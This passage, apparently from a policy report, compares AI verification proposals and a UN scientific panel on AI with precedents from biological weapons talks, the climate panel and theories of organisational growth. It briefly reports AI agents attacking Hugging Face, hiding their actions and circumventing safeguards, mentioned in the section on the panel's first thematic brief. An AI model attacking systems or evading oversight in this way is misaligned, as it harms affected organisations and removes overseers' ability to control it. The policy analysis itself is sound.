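The last three could begin with little preparation. The first three would probably be open to cheating until engineers had built and attacked them many times. The proposals cover only work that uses thousands of advanced chips for months, so they would not apply to an ordinary company or university laboratory.

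On 24 November 2026, a group of Chinese and Western researchers published a paper on the same subject, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026). According to the abstract, they discuss how to turn broad goals into concrete, checkable claims and compare approaches based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. They add that the methods vary in maturity, and that any workable arrangement will need more testing and the involvement of governments and industry. The mix of nationalities resembles that of the Geneva group, but governments appointed the Geneva experts, whereas a non-profit, the Safe AI Forum, published this paper.

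### The laboratories' letter

The most prominent call for such tools came on 28 July 2026, when employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other developers published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to back international work on the methods and institutions needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems build their successors.

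An open letter from AI lab employees had 1,134 signatures at launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The software developer Simon Willison later counted 1,324, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) described the letter as a request for tools to slow AI down "if it ever becomes necessary". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who strongly endorsed the letter, stressed in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that it asked for preparation, not a change of pace now.

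The signatories' difficulty was that a developer that slows down alone loses ground to its competitors (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). Countries face the same problem, so the letter asked for an international effort. The letter went to a government whose president told the UN eight weeks later that international oversight of AI was a "globalist scheme".

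### Does a way of checking invite the limit?

Kratsios's warning about drift applies more to this research than to most of the Network's work. Test methods have many uses, but the one obvious use of a tool for proving that nobody is running a large training job is to enforce a rule against such jobs. Without the tool, a government can reject the rule solely because compliance cannot be checked. Once the tool exists, governments lose that argument, which is the easiest one against the rule, and the people who built the tool will want it used.

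The researchers partly agree. Scher and Thiergart say that good verification could be "a catalyst for international agreements" and that ideal coordination might restrict dangerous AI development, perhaps with international approval of a developer's argument that its system is safe. Such approval would be licensing, but they mention it as a possible goal and build their analysis around simpler ones. Baker and colleagues give the example of a rule barring developers from releasing a model widely until tests have shown the risks to be manageable.

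The reply is that states cannot weigh a limit if they cannot check whether others comply with it. Baker and colleagues argue that a government may refuse to restrain itself if it can't tell whether its rivals are doing the same, because one-sided restraint would leave it behind. Without verification, a government that would like a mutual limit must either trust its rivals or reject the limit. That may please someone who opposes all limits on AI, but it should be less welcome to someone who cares only about sovereignty, since a government with fewer real options has less control over its own policy.

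Research can also weaken the case for a limit. The 1958 experts found that underground tests would leave dozens of unexplained events a year, and governments settled for a ban that did not cover those tests. In AI, research might show that nobody can reliably check compliance with some popular proposals. It might even lead governments to loosen existing controls. The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to whole countries, and Baker and colleagues suggest that a way to verify how buyers use the chips could let American companies sell more of them.

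The test ban also offers some reassurance about preparatory bodies drifting into binding control. Its monitoring network made the limit on testing possible and greatly weakened the US Senate's objection about secret tests. But countries can still easily refuse the treaty, and the network has not led either the United States or China to ratify it.

The comparison is limited because a seismometer can report a nuclear test but can't prevent one. Some proposed AI tools would sit inside the chips or beside them, and a device that can monitor what a chip is doing might also be able to stop it. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that verification could hinder innovation and concentrate power, and they recommend requiring several parties to approve any enforcement through such devices. A stricter safeguard would be to develop only tools that measure and report, and to let governments debate separately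 whether anyone should have the power to switch chips off.

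## Biological weapons: verification studies that ended without a verifier

The Biological Weapons Convention took effect in 1975 and has 189 members, according to The Washington Times (2025), but nobody is responsible for checking whether they obey it. The test ban, by contrast, has a monitoring network but is not in force. In the 1990s the convention's members came close to creating an inspectorate, and they began with a technical study much like current research on how to verify AI agreements.

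### A ban without inspectors

Members of the convention, which opened for signature in 1972, promise not to make or keep biological weapons. They may hold any microbe or toxin for a peaceful purpose, but only in types and amounts that fit the purpose. Because this rule doesn't rely on a list of forbidden germs, the ban has stayed relevant as biology has changed. The rule also makes cheating hard to prove, since the same equipment can grow bacteria for a vaccine or a weapon. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, but a veto can block action there.

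The Soviet Union, which held such a veto, helped write the convention, joined it, and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history, partly inside apparently civilian laboratories. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Moscow did not admit the truth until 1992.

Since 1987, members had been voluntarily exchanging yearly reports on matters such as high-security laboratories and unusual disease outbreaks. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, found that by 1993 only 58 of more than 130 members had ever sent a report, and that 12 had sent one every year.

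### What the experts found

In September 1991 the members set up a group of government experts, known as VEREX, to study whether verification was technically possible. The group had no authority to negotiate. For each method, the experts had to consider how well it would distinguish banned from legitimate work, what it would cost, and how it would affect research and commercial secrets.

The same mandate provided that, if a majority of members asked, a conference would meet to consider the findings and decide whether to go further. The members had agreed to this openly and kept the decision for themselves, though a critic could fairly call it a plan for expansion written into a study.

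According to VEREX's *Report* (1993), the experts met in Geneva four times between March 1992 and September 1993. They collected 21 methods that delegations had suggested, ranging from reading scientific journals and studying satellite images to interviewing staff and stationing monitors permanently at a plant. They described how each worked and judged its strengths and weaknesses. They also examined five combinations to see whether some methods worked better together, but noted that these were only illustrations because designing a verification system was outside their mandate.

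The Netherlands and Canada carried out a trial inspection at a large vaccine factory, and Britain carried out one at a pilot plant for medicines. All three governments reported that the inspectors' access had not exposed commercial secrets.

The experts agreed that no single method could show whether a country was breaking the ban, and that some methods could not tell forbidden work from permitted work. Many would need agreed lists of dangerous agents and quantities, which would be difficult to draw up. Some delegations worried about the cost, and about protecting companies and national security. Even so, the group judged that some of the methods would strengthen the convention, and that combining them could yield better information. The experts adopted the report by consensus, so governments that later disagreed about verification had all accepted both its favorable findings and its reservations.

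### From a study to a draft treaty

A majority of members asked for a conference, and 79 of them met in Geneva in September 1994, according to the BWC Special Conference's *Draft Final Report* (1994). They created the Ad Hoc Group to draft proposals "to be included, as appropriate, in a legally binding instrument" (mandate quoted in Dando and Whitby, 2025). Within three years, governments had gone from commissioning a technical study to negotiating binding rules. The Hungarian ambassador Tibor Tóth chaired the study, the conference and then the negotiations, the kind of continuity critics of preparatory bodies expect. However, governments chose him each time, and the United States took part throughout.

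The negotiators started work in 1995. The Acronym Institute recorded that the convention's members called for faster progress in 1996, but by 2001 the draft protocol had grown to 343 pages, with brackets around the many passages still in dispute. In March of that year Tóth offered a shorter compromise. Governments would declare some of their biological facilities, and a new international organisation would visit a random selection of them and could investigate suspicions. Even this plan did not require licences for research.

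### The American refusal

More than 50 of the roughly 55 governments active in the talks supported using Tóth's text as the basis for a final decision when they met in July 2001. On 25 July the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told them that the United States could not accept it, even with amendments. The George W. Bush administration had reviewed the whole approach after taking office in January. Mahley set out his reasons in the Washington File's *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001).

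He mainly argued that inspections would detect very little. He compared biology with chemistry, where a treaty with inspections already existed. Factories that make the ingredients of chemical weapons are fairly few and easy to recognise, but the United States alone had thousands, perhaps tens of thousands, of biological facilities that might be relevant, and their number and locations kept changing. Inspectors would see a random sample of an incomplete list. Most of their visits would be to countries with large biotechnology industries, which he thought were the least likely to cheat. He added that even the most intrusive inspections physically possible would not produce reliable information.

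Mahley also thought the visits could do harm. An inspector might work out a company's production capacity, and from that its expected sales, or learn how it arranged its equipment. The United States had the largest biodefence programme of any country in the talks and the most secrets to lose. Some governments also wanted exporting countries to give up their separate controls on sales of biological equipment in return for the protocol. Mahley called this demand flatly unacceptable and doubted that the Senate would ratify the resulting protocol.

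The argument about detection was the strongest, and VEREX had partly anticipated it. Opponents of a protocol drew much of their material from the 1993 findings, and people who object to AI bodies tend to overlook that preparatory research can have this effect. But Mahley went further than the experts, who thought a combination of methods could help. His argument about commercial secrets fit poorly with the three governments' trial inspections, though these were few and the experts had said that the problem needed more work.

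Some American specialists disagreed with him. James Leonard, a former ambassador, had told a House subcommittee two weeks earlier that, despite the draft's imperfections, "our interests would be served and our security enhanced" by completing it (State Department, 2001).

The refusal ended the negotiations. Rissanen (2001) called it a double rejection in *United States Rejects Protocol* because the United States had turned down both the text and any further work on a text. On the last day of a review conference that December, the United States proposed ending the Ad Hoc Group's mandate, and the members adjourned for a year without a final declaration.

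Other governments might have caused the talks to fail anyway. The Acronym Institute found much deeper disagreements than a split between the United States and everyone else. For example, some developing countries disagreed with most Western exporters over export controls. Because of the American decision, these governments never found out whether they could have reached a compromise.

### What the refusal protected, and what it cost

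Mahley's defenders can say that the decision blocked a weak inspection system that would have given the world false confidence and exposed American biodefence research. Mahley also told reporters that the ban still bound all 143 countries then in the convention, according to the Washington File (2001).

Critics of the decision answer that an unverified ban did not stop the Soviet weapons program. The program is good evidence that a major power can cheat on a huge scale, but not that the protocol would have caught it. Random visits to declared sites would have depended on Soviet officials declaring the right ones. Investigating a suspicious outbreak like the one at Sverdlovsk might have done more.

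A smaller experiment with inspections was also discouraging. In 1992 Russia, the United States and Britain agreed to allow visits to one another's biological sites. GAO, which audits the American government for Congress, hoped that these visits and the VEREX study might show how to overcome the obstacles to verification. The visits ended within a few years, and Russia never opened its main military laboratories.

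Biological weapons have not spread as widely as many people feared. In CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), Richard Guthrie, who has reported on Biological Weapons Convention meetings since 2006, gives the treaty much of the credit. He may be right, but it is hard to be sure without inspections, because a well-hidden programme would not appear in the record.

### Three staff

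In 2006 the members created an Implementation Support Unit with a staff of three, and in 2022 they added a fourth post. The convention's entire budget, including meetings, was about $1.4 million a year around 2020, roughly a hundredth of what the test-ban commission spends.

The unit does mostly clerical work. It organises meetings, keeps a list of national contact points, collects the yearly reports on laboratories and outbreaks, and encourages more countries to join the convention. It also runs a programme that brought 33 experts from developing countries to the August 2026 session. The convention had 155 members at the end of 2006 and has gained more since. The number of yearly reports rose from 65 in 2013 (BioWeapons Prevention Project, 2014) to at least 117 in 2025, the sixth record in a row (CBW Events, 2025). But the staff have no power to check whether a report is true.

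After 20 years of useful service, the unit still depends on its members for every post, and they may soon ask it to do more. In December 2025 delegates noted that a draft agreement gave it new tasks without new money. The following February they agreed on a paragraph expanding its role but left the number of additional staff blank (CBW Events, 2026).

### Verification returns to the agenda

The members returned to the subject in 2022, when they set up a working group on strengthening the convention. Its seven topics include compliance and verification. According to the BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025), the decision did not change the Ad Hoc Group's 1994 mandate. The Ad Hoc Group therefore still formally exists, although it has not negotiated since 2001. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, said the new group had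 broken a 21-year deadlock.

The members had hoped to finish by the end of 2025 but missed that date. According to the support unit, they had provisionally agreed on 93.5 per cent of the text by the end of their August 2026 session. They had largely settled the design of a body to advise on new science and made progress on a second body to promote cooperation on peaceful uses of biology. Any government can still withdraw its agreement to individual paragraphs if the members fail to adopt the whole text.

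The draft's provisions on verification would mostly lead to more talks. CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reported a clear consensus in February that the review conference due in 2027 should create an open-ended group on compliance and verification. The United States wanted to confine the group's discussions to the ban itself and the duty to destroy existing stocks, while other countries wanted them to cover more of the convention, in some cases including trade and cooperation. The reference to "possible legally-binding measures" was also contentious, and American diplomats raised questions about such language again in August.

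On 23 September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an international effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention with "the AI verification system that everyone can trust". But the next day Kratsios rejected centralised control of AI at the Security Council. The New American, a magazine that puts national sovereignty first, complained in *Trump Pushes UN-Backed AI System to Enforce Bioweapons Ban* that the plan contradicted the president's attacks on globalism. Fluegel (2025), writing for the Carnegie Endowment, called the pledge unexpected. The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2025) found little substance in it, though the pledge seemed to reverse more than two decades of American opposition to verification.

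AI has since made the subject more urgent. The working group's chairman opened the August session by citing reports that researchers had used AI to design new viruses. Others doubt that diplomacy can help. Lewis (2026), in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, dismissed calls for an agreement on AI and biological weapons as "disconnected from reality".

The working group has one session left, from 7 to 11 December 2026. Bencini warned in August that without agreement "the whole process risks imploding". Some delegates have privately begun to discuss using another forum, and Guthrie suggests the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of biological weapons.

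### How one government could stop it

In this case the first two steps of the objection happened quickly. The experts of 1991 had no power to require anything, and within three years governments were negotiating an organisation with the right to visit laboratories. But the member states authorised that expansion themselves, through a majority request and a conference decision. The new organisation never opened, and the protocol never applied to anyone who had not consented to it. The support unit and the working group still cannot require anything.

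The American refusal kept the verification work from becoming binding, although the other countries could have adopted the protocol without the United States, as they had adopted the test ban without India. A protocol without it would have covered much less of what it was meant to check, because the United States had the largest biodefence programme and a huge biotechnology industry. The negotiators were also used to working by consensus.

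The United States has similar weight in AI, as France found at the G7. The events of 2001 offer some reassurance to anyone who fears that AI studies will turn into binding rules, because a new government halted a process its predecessor had supported for years. But a consensus rule lets any other country do the same. In 2026 Iran and Russia have raised the most persistent objections in the working group, and either could block the verification system that Trump said his administration would build.

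## Scientific panels: the climate panel and the UN panel on AI

The experts who studied biological weapons submitted one report and left the rest to diplomats. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has been reporting since 1990. It can't give orders either, but governments have used its findings while negotiating a convention and two later treaties. The UN's scientific panel on AI copies part of the IPCC's design, so the IPCC is the closest precedent for a body that only assesses evidence while others decide whether to base rules on it.

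### Relevant to policy without prescribing it

Two UN bodies, one for weather and one for the environment, founded the climate panel in 1988. Every six or seven years, hundreds of volunteer scientists review published research on the climate, the effects of warming and ways to limit it. The panel does no research itself. Under its rules, the reports should be relevant to policy without prescribing it. The scientists may estimate how fast emissions would have to fall to keep warming below a given level, but they may not tell governments to choose that level.

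The climate panel's member governments agree on the outline of each report and elect the scientists who lead it. When a draft is ready, their delegates meet the authors, usually for about a week, and go through the summary for policymakers line by line until no delegation objects. The authors can reject a change that contradicts the underlying chapters, which the delegates do not rewrite. In 2014, for example, delegates removed charts of emissions by countries' income group from one summary, but the charts stayed in the full report.

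A government that has approved a sentence will find it awkward to dispute it later. But the approval procedure also lets a few determined governments hold up the work. Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI for a bloc of 134 developing countries, writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that approval has become harder as climate change has become more politicised. In 2024 and 2025, governments repeatedly failed to agree on when the climate panel's next reports should appear.

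The climate panel's formal powers have not changed since 1988. It can't inspect a power station, fine a government or make anyone follow its advice. Its secretariat in Geneva still has fewer than two dozen people. It has gained great authority as a source of evidence, but contrary to the objection, the staff and money never followed.

### Did the reports cause the treaties?

The climate panel's history looks like the sequence that critics of preparatory bodies describe. In December 1988, when the panel was new, the UN General Assembly asked it to consider, among other things, elements for a possible climate convention, and one of the panel's working groups wrote some. The panel finished its first report in 1990, and that December the General Assembly opened negotiations on a convention. Governments adopted the text in May 1992, and more than 150 of them signed it in Rio de Janeiro the next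 month.

However, the General Assembly gave the negotiations to a new committee of its own instead of the panel, partly because developing countries wanted a larger say than they had in the panel. The panel lost its most political task just as the politics became serious, and its scientists returned to assessing research.

Governments also ignored much of what the scientists reported. The scientists calculated in 1990 that keeping carbon dioxide in the air at its existing level would require cutting emissions immediately by more than 60 per cent. The convention contained no binding target because the United States under George H. W. Bush would not accept one. Richer countries agreed only to aim to return to their 1990 emissions.

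The order of events suggests that the climate panel's reports informed the later treaties but did not drive them. In April 1995, governments agreed to negotiate what became the Kyoto Protocol, eight months before they approved the panel's second report. They began the talks that led to the Paris Agreement in late 2011, almost two years before the first part of the fifth report. The negotiations also influenced the panel's work. In Paris in 2015, governments asked it to study what it would take to limit warming to 1.5 degrees.

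*Global Warming of 1.5°C*, the climate panel's 2018 report, found that limiting warming to that level would require global carbon dioxide emissions to reach net zero around 2050, meaning that people would remove as much as they emitted. Within a year Britain had written a net-zero target for 2050 into law on the advice of its official climate advisers, who relied heavily on the report, and dozens of governments adopted similar targets. The finding had become something close to an international norm, but each government had to adopt it, and others refused. At the UN climate conference in December 2018, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait would not let the meeting formally "welcome" the report.

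The climate panel probably made a treaty more likely by giving governments an account of the problem that they had all approved. Thirty-four years after the climate convention, binding control is still weak. Kyoto set binding limits only for richer countries, the United States never ratified it, and Canada left. Under the Paris Agreement, each country chooses its own target and faces no penalty for missing it. Fossil fuel emissions are well over 50 per cent higher than in 1990.

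### The part that did become compulsory

The panel publishes methods for estimating emissions from sources such as cement works and cattle herds, and these methods have gained legal force through treaties. The Kyoto Protocol required countries with emissions targets to use methods that the panel had accepted and the treaty's members had agreed on. The rules of the Paris Agreement now require every member to use the panel's 2006 guidelines.

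This resembles what happened to food standards, but the climate negotiators tied the duty to a particular edition, so newer guidelines aren't binding until the treaty's members approve them. If governments negotiate a treaty on AI, they are likely to need agreed ways of measuring what models can do, and they could copy this arrangement. The Network is more likely to produce such methods than a panel that reviews published research.

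### The American withdrawal

On 7 January 2026 President Trump ordered the United States to leave 66 international organisations and agreements, including the climate panel and the climate convention. The White House called them wasteful or contrary to American sovereignty and prosperity, and criticised climate policies and global governance. These reasons applied to dozens of bodies at once and were not a finding that the climate panel had exceeded its mandate.

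The United States could leave the climate panel easily because the panel has no treaty that members must withdraw from, whereas leaving the convention takes a year's notice. American scientists can still write for the panel if universities or other observer organisations nominate them. The panel lost one of its main funders, but its work continues.

The withdrawal also had a drawback for a government worried about drift. An American delegation could previously object to any sentence in a summary, but other governments will now settle the wording without it. They can still use the reports to write laws, some of which affect American companies. In January 2026, for instance, the European Union began charging importers of steel, cement and some other goods for the carbon emitted in making them. The EU decided on that charge itself and did not need the panel's permission or help, but a country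 outside the system has fewer ways to influence such decisions.

### A panel on AI with fewer government controls

The General Assembly set out the AI panel's mandate in resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). The panel's 40 members synthesise existing research and publish one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report a year, plus shorter thematic briefs when they think they are needed. Members serve for three years in a personal capacity, must disclose conflicts of interest and can't be UN employees. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer. The UN provides staff support "within existing resources".

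The negotiators tightened the limit on military AI. In a June 2025 draft of the same title (United Nations, 2025), the resolution only "focuses on" AI outside the military. The July draft limited the panel's own activities to non-military AI, and the final resolution kept that limit. The panel has applied it strictly, treating even some risks from chemical and biological technology as outside its mandate.

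In other respects governments have less control over this panel than over the climate panel. No assembly of member states approves its outline or summary. According to Oweke, a former negotiator, developing countries wanted a way for governments to give administrative guidance, but richer countries strongly opposed it. Oweke says governments also limited UN staff to logistical support because UN agencies compete for mandates and lobby governments to enlarge them. This supports the objection's claim about bureaucracies, but it also shows that governments know about the problem and can write rules against it.

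The resolution left open how the panel should set its own procedures. Oweke writes that the governments couldn't agree on detailed principles and adopted a vague text so that they would have one. He also doubts that the panel can be wholly independent of industry, because four members have their main jobs at large American technology companies.

This freedom both raises and lowers the risk of drift. The AI panel can publish quickly, on subjects governments did not choose and in words they did not approve. But no government has endorsed those words, so a minister can dismiss them more easily than a summary that the minister's own delegates accepted line by line.

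The United States still objected when the General Assembly voted to appoint the members in February 2026. Lovelace, an American diplomat, criticised the selection as not transparent. "We will not cede authority over AI to international bodies", Lovelace said, warning that authoritarian governments might influence them, according to the Inquirer, a Philippine newspaper. The UN had chosen the 40 members, who include two Americans and two Chinese, from more than 2,600 candidates.

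### The July report and the Geneva dialogue

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published its *Preliminary Report* in July. Its members describe an "evidence dilemma", in which governments must either act on AI before good evidence exists or wait until it may be too late. They also list questions they can't yet answer, including whether AI will raise productivity across whole economies. They found more than 40 types of governance instrument in use and little evidence about how well any of them works. This finding gives no reason to prefer binding rules to voluntary ones, so it does little to support the regulation that critics expect the report to prepare the way for.

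The panel presented the report at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) write in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that the co-chairs, Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa, made no policy recommendations because they thought doing so would politicise the evidence. The meeting was open to all 193 UN members, companies and campaigners. The United States took part at working level, and its representative spoke about adoption and economic growth.

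The organisers had received more than 1,500 written submissions beforehand. Most groups ranked safety first, but governments put capacity-building first, meaning help with the skills, computers and institutions that a country needs to use AI. If these submissions are a fair guide, most governments came to the UN for access to the technology and had much less interest in restraining the few countries that develop it.

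UN Secretary-General Guterres called in Geneva for a global governance system for AI. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) lists four initiatives that he announced there: a child safety pledge, a network for capacity-building, a global fund for AI and a scheme for environmental transparency. None of them gives the UN power over a developer, but they are still evidence for the objection's second step, since the head of an organisation was proposing new tasks for it. His term ends on 31 December 2026, and his successor will have to decide which initiatives to pursue.

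Parts of the panel's own report also go beyond summarising research. Its members wrote that structured talks between developers, governments and scientists are "critical" and that existing venues are too partial, and they called a UN-based platform "one promising option". The wording is mild, and they presented the platform as a complement to other venues. Still, this is a UN panel suggesting a larger role for the UN, and the climate panel's delegates would probably have fought over such a suggestion. The members also wrote that they stood ready "to take on new tasks as set by Member States", so they are willing to take on a larger role but leave the decision to governments.

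### Are the panel's choices political?

Some of the sharpest criticism of the UN panel comes from people who want more control over AI companies. McNeil (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN's Vision Entrenches It*, argues that evidence can't settle what counts as an opportunity or a risk, or which forms of governance deserve attention. He says the panel assumes that AI should spread quickly to poorer countries, which will then depend on the same few companies whose power the panel worries about. He also faults the panel for not recommending reforms to redistribute that power, though this is partly a complaint about its mandate, which forbids it to prescribe policy.

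The panel's first thematic brief, published on 21 September 2026, drew a similar objection. It examined the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. In the UN press release *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the panel warned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own and hide what they do. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, replied that this framing treats a company's failure of oversight as a technical puzzle and neglects ordinary legal liability. They also questioned why the panel had picked this incident and how openly the panel works. Dignum had sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating such a panel, so she isn't hostile to the idea.

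The panel acknowledged in the press release that the company had overlooked basic cybersecurity practices, which gives some support to the other side. But the choice of emphasis matters for policy, because national courts and regulators can deal with much of the problem if it is mainly careless companies, while the case for international rules is stronger if agents may escape human control and cross borders. The panel leaned towards the second view when it suggested that AI safety may be becoming a matter of "collective security". At the UN this phrase normally refers to the work of the Security Council, the one body that can impose binding measures on states.

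The climate panel faces the same difficulty and handles it by letting governments argue over the questions and the summary. This makes the politics open but slows the work. The AI panel's members make these choices themselves, which is faster but makes it easier to accuse them of having an agenda. Publishing the reasons for choosing each topic would answer some of that criticism.

### The Finnish-Norwegian call

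On the day the brief came out, the Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, launched an appeal to companies and governments, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which is on the Finnish presidency's website. Its 22 original signatories came from 20 countries and the European Commission. Eleven of the countries are clearly European, and the others include Australia, Canada, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed at the launch, according to The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026). Only half of the Network's ten members had signed.

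The signatories asked for three things:

1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including "mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation", and give qualified evaluators enough access to assess the risks.
2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure that every region has access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
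3. UN members should use the mechanisms they already have and consider founding a new international body. It would be able to "set standards, enable verification, and convene states" once AI models passed certain thresholds of ability.

The word "mandatory" is ambiguous. The signatories addressed the demand to companies, which can make testing compulsory for their own staff without any law. They did not say who would enforce the tests or what would happen to a model that did badly. Licensing requires somebody with the authority to refuse permission, which the call does not provide for. The call still includes much of what licensing would need. If a law required independent tests before release and set a minimum result, developers would in effect need permission to release a model.

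The proposed institution would combine functions that other bodies already have. Codex and the Financial Action Task Force set standards, and the nuclear agencies carry out verification. Støre compared it to the IAEA, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). Of the three functions of standard-setting, verification and convening, the power to "convene" states is the weakest, since governments would still decide what to do. Much would depend on who set the thresholds. If the institution's staff did, they would control when governments had to discuss a model, and the discussion would start from their assessment.

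So far, governments have agreed to none of this. The world leaders' call for oversight isn't binding, creates no agency and specifies no thresholds, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*.

### Did the call rest on the panel's work?

The brief and the call appeared on the same day and cited the same kind of incident. Guterres welcomed both in one post and endorsed the idea of exploring an institution, according to Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland*.

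The call never mentions the panel. It refers to warnings from "leading scientists and executives" and to systems that had circumvented safeguards. Støre said concerns raised by people in AI companies had prompted the initiative. Leaders in 20 countries must also have agreed on the wording before the brief was public. The most likely explanation is that the summer's incidents prompted both documents. The July report might have made some governments more receptive, but there is no direct evidence of this.

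Future appeals may rely more on the panel. Gill, the UN's technology envoy, said that the report had put certain realities on the record and made them "impossible to set aside", according to the United Nations. Governments regularly set aside scientific findings, as they did in 1992, so the claim is too strong, but it describes how a panel without powers hopes to have influence.

### Singapore, China and the United States

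Singapore, whose prime minister had signed the call, went further than its text. Its foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told the General Assembly that the UN should consider an approach like the one it took to climate change, including "a UN framework convention on AI safeguards". A framework convention starts with general duties and regular meetings, and its members add specific obligations later. So a government friendly to AI governance has publicly proposed the path critics predict, in which a scientific panel is followed by a convention and then by detailed rules. Balakrishnan also suggested an institution to set common technical standards.

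China did not sign, but it doesn't reject international oversight through the UN. Its ambassador, Fu Cong, told the Security Council that governments should form "a consensus-based global governance framework at an early date", The Irish Times reported. China is also building its own institution. Tanner and colleagues report that 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai in July to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization. American opposition to UN bodies can't stop this organization from opening, and the United States will have no say in its mandate if it doesn't join.

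The United States would accept only a narrow arrangement with China. Trump and Xi Jinping agreed on a hotline for warning each other of high-risk AI incidents. Trump told reporters he saw no reason for more: "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." Kratsios had given his warning about drift at the Security Council meeting where Fu spoke.

These disagreements came as interest in AI was rising sharply. Delegations mentioned AI in 128 of 194 statements to the General Assembly in September 2026, whereas five delegations had mentioned it four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

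### Has either panel outgrown its mandate?

The climate panel has not gained binding control. Its influence grew enormously but its powers did not, because governments put the binding rules in treaties that each of them could refuse. Governments authorised this expansion of climate rules, and it happened outside the panel. A critic can fairly reply that this distinction offers little comfort, since the panel's study was meant from the beginning to help prepare a convention, and a convention followed. Anyone who opposed climate rules in 1988 had good reason to be suspicious of the panel, but would have been wrong to expect it to become a regulator.

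The AI panel can't require anything either, and its mandate has not changed since August 2025. Its remarks about a UN platform and collective security come close to breaching the "non-prescriptive" requirement, and they are easier to publish because governments don't have to approve them. They are too slight to count as mission creep, but a series of reports recommending particular institutions would qualify. The Finnish-Norwegian call is a public request from elected leaders, so anything it produced would be authorised expansion. Like an "IAEA for AI", the new institution could verify little without American and Chinese consent.

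The Global Dialogue meets again in New York in May 2027 and will have the panel's next annual report to consider. The meeting's co-chairs must consult governments and agree on "common understandings" about priorities for international AI governance, which will feed into a wider UN review of digital policy. During that review, in the General Assembly session that opens in September 2027, member states may decide whether the panel and the Dialogue continue.

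The resolution doesn't specify what happens if the Assembly decides nothing. The panel members' terms run until 11 February 2029, according to Minkara of the UN's information centre in Washington. Some participants whose views Tanner and colleagues summarised believed the Dialogue had authority for only one more meeting. Governments that take part in the review can use it to limit either body by setting an end date or adding an approval procedure.

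## How often international organizations expand, stall or die

The Financial Action Task Force gained great influence over countries that never joined it, while the climate panel's formal powers have not changed. Choosing only one of these examples could support either side of the argument over whether preparatory bodies drift towards control. Both are also well known, which creates another bias, because people rarely write histories of bodies that closed after a few years. In *Death of international organizations*, Eilstrup-Sangiovanni (2018) similarly complains that scholars in her field who explain why NATO outlived the Cold War seldom compare it with the alliances that dissolved.

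Political scientists have since collected data on dozens or hundreds of organisations at a time. These data give a fairer picture of how often organisations grow, stall or close, but are less helpful for judging whether a body that governments set up to study something ends up regulating it.

### Why they might grow

*Delegation under anarchy*, by Hawkins, Lake and colleagues, applies delegation theory to international organisations, treating member states like a client who hires a specialist. Governments hand a task to a common staff because that takes fewer resources than each doing it alone. The staff soon know more about the work than the officials who supervise them, and the governments often disagree about what they want. According to the theory, the staff can therefore follow their own preferences as long as enough members would rather accept the result than go to the trouble of reversing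 it, and they have more freedom when members are divided. The IAEA's officials used this kind of freedom when they changed how they decide which countries to inspect most closely.

In a 1999 article, Michael Barnett and Martha Finnemore traced the growth of international organizations to their officials' expertise. Officials decide what counts as a refugee or a sound economy, and governments come to adopt their definitions. When officials define a problem more broadly, their job grows, and they may sincerely believe they are only doing it properly. Governments founded the International Monetary Fund, a common example, to oversee exchange rates and lend to countries short of foreign currency. Its economists concluded that the shortages often had domestic causes, and the Fund began asking borrowers to change their budgets and later their banking and trade policies. This theory comes closest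 to describing mission creep, and it could apply to AI institutes that decide which abilities make a model dangerous. Closer supervision would do little to limit this growth if the supervisors had already adopted the staff's definitions.

Ernst Haas, who studied European integration in the 1950s, thought cooperation itself created pressure to expand. Once governments ran a common market in coal and steel, differences in their transport charges and taxes began to distort it, and the companies, unions and officials who had gained from the first agreement asked for another. Haas called this spillover. Governments approve every step, so spillover is authorised expansion, but earlier steps make the next one harder to refuse.

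According to Tana Johnson, officials from existing international organisations often help to design new ones, and they tend to prefer less control by governments, partly because tight control lets governments interfere in the work. A new body may therefore start with more independence than its members would have chosen to give it. But governments kept close control of the climate panel even though two UN agencies founded it, and they gave UN staff only a supporting role in the AI panel.

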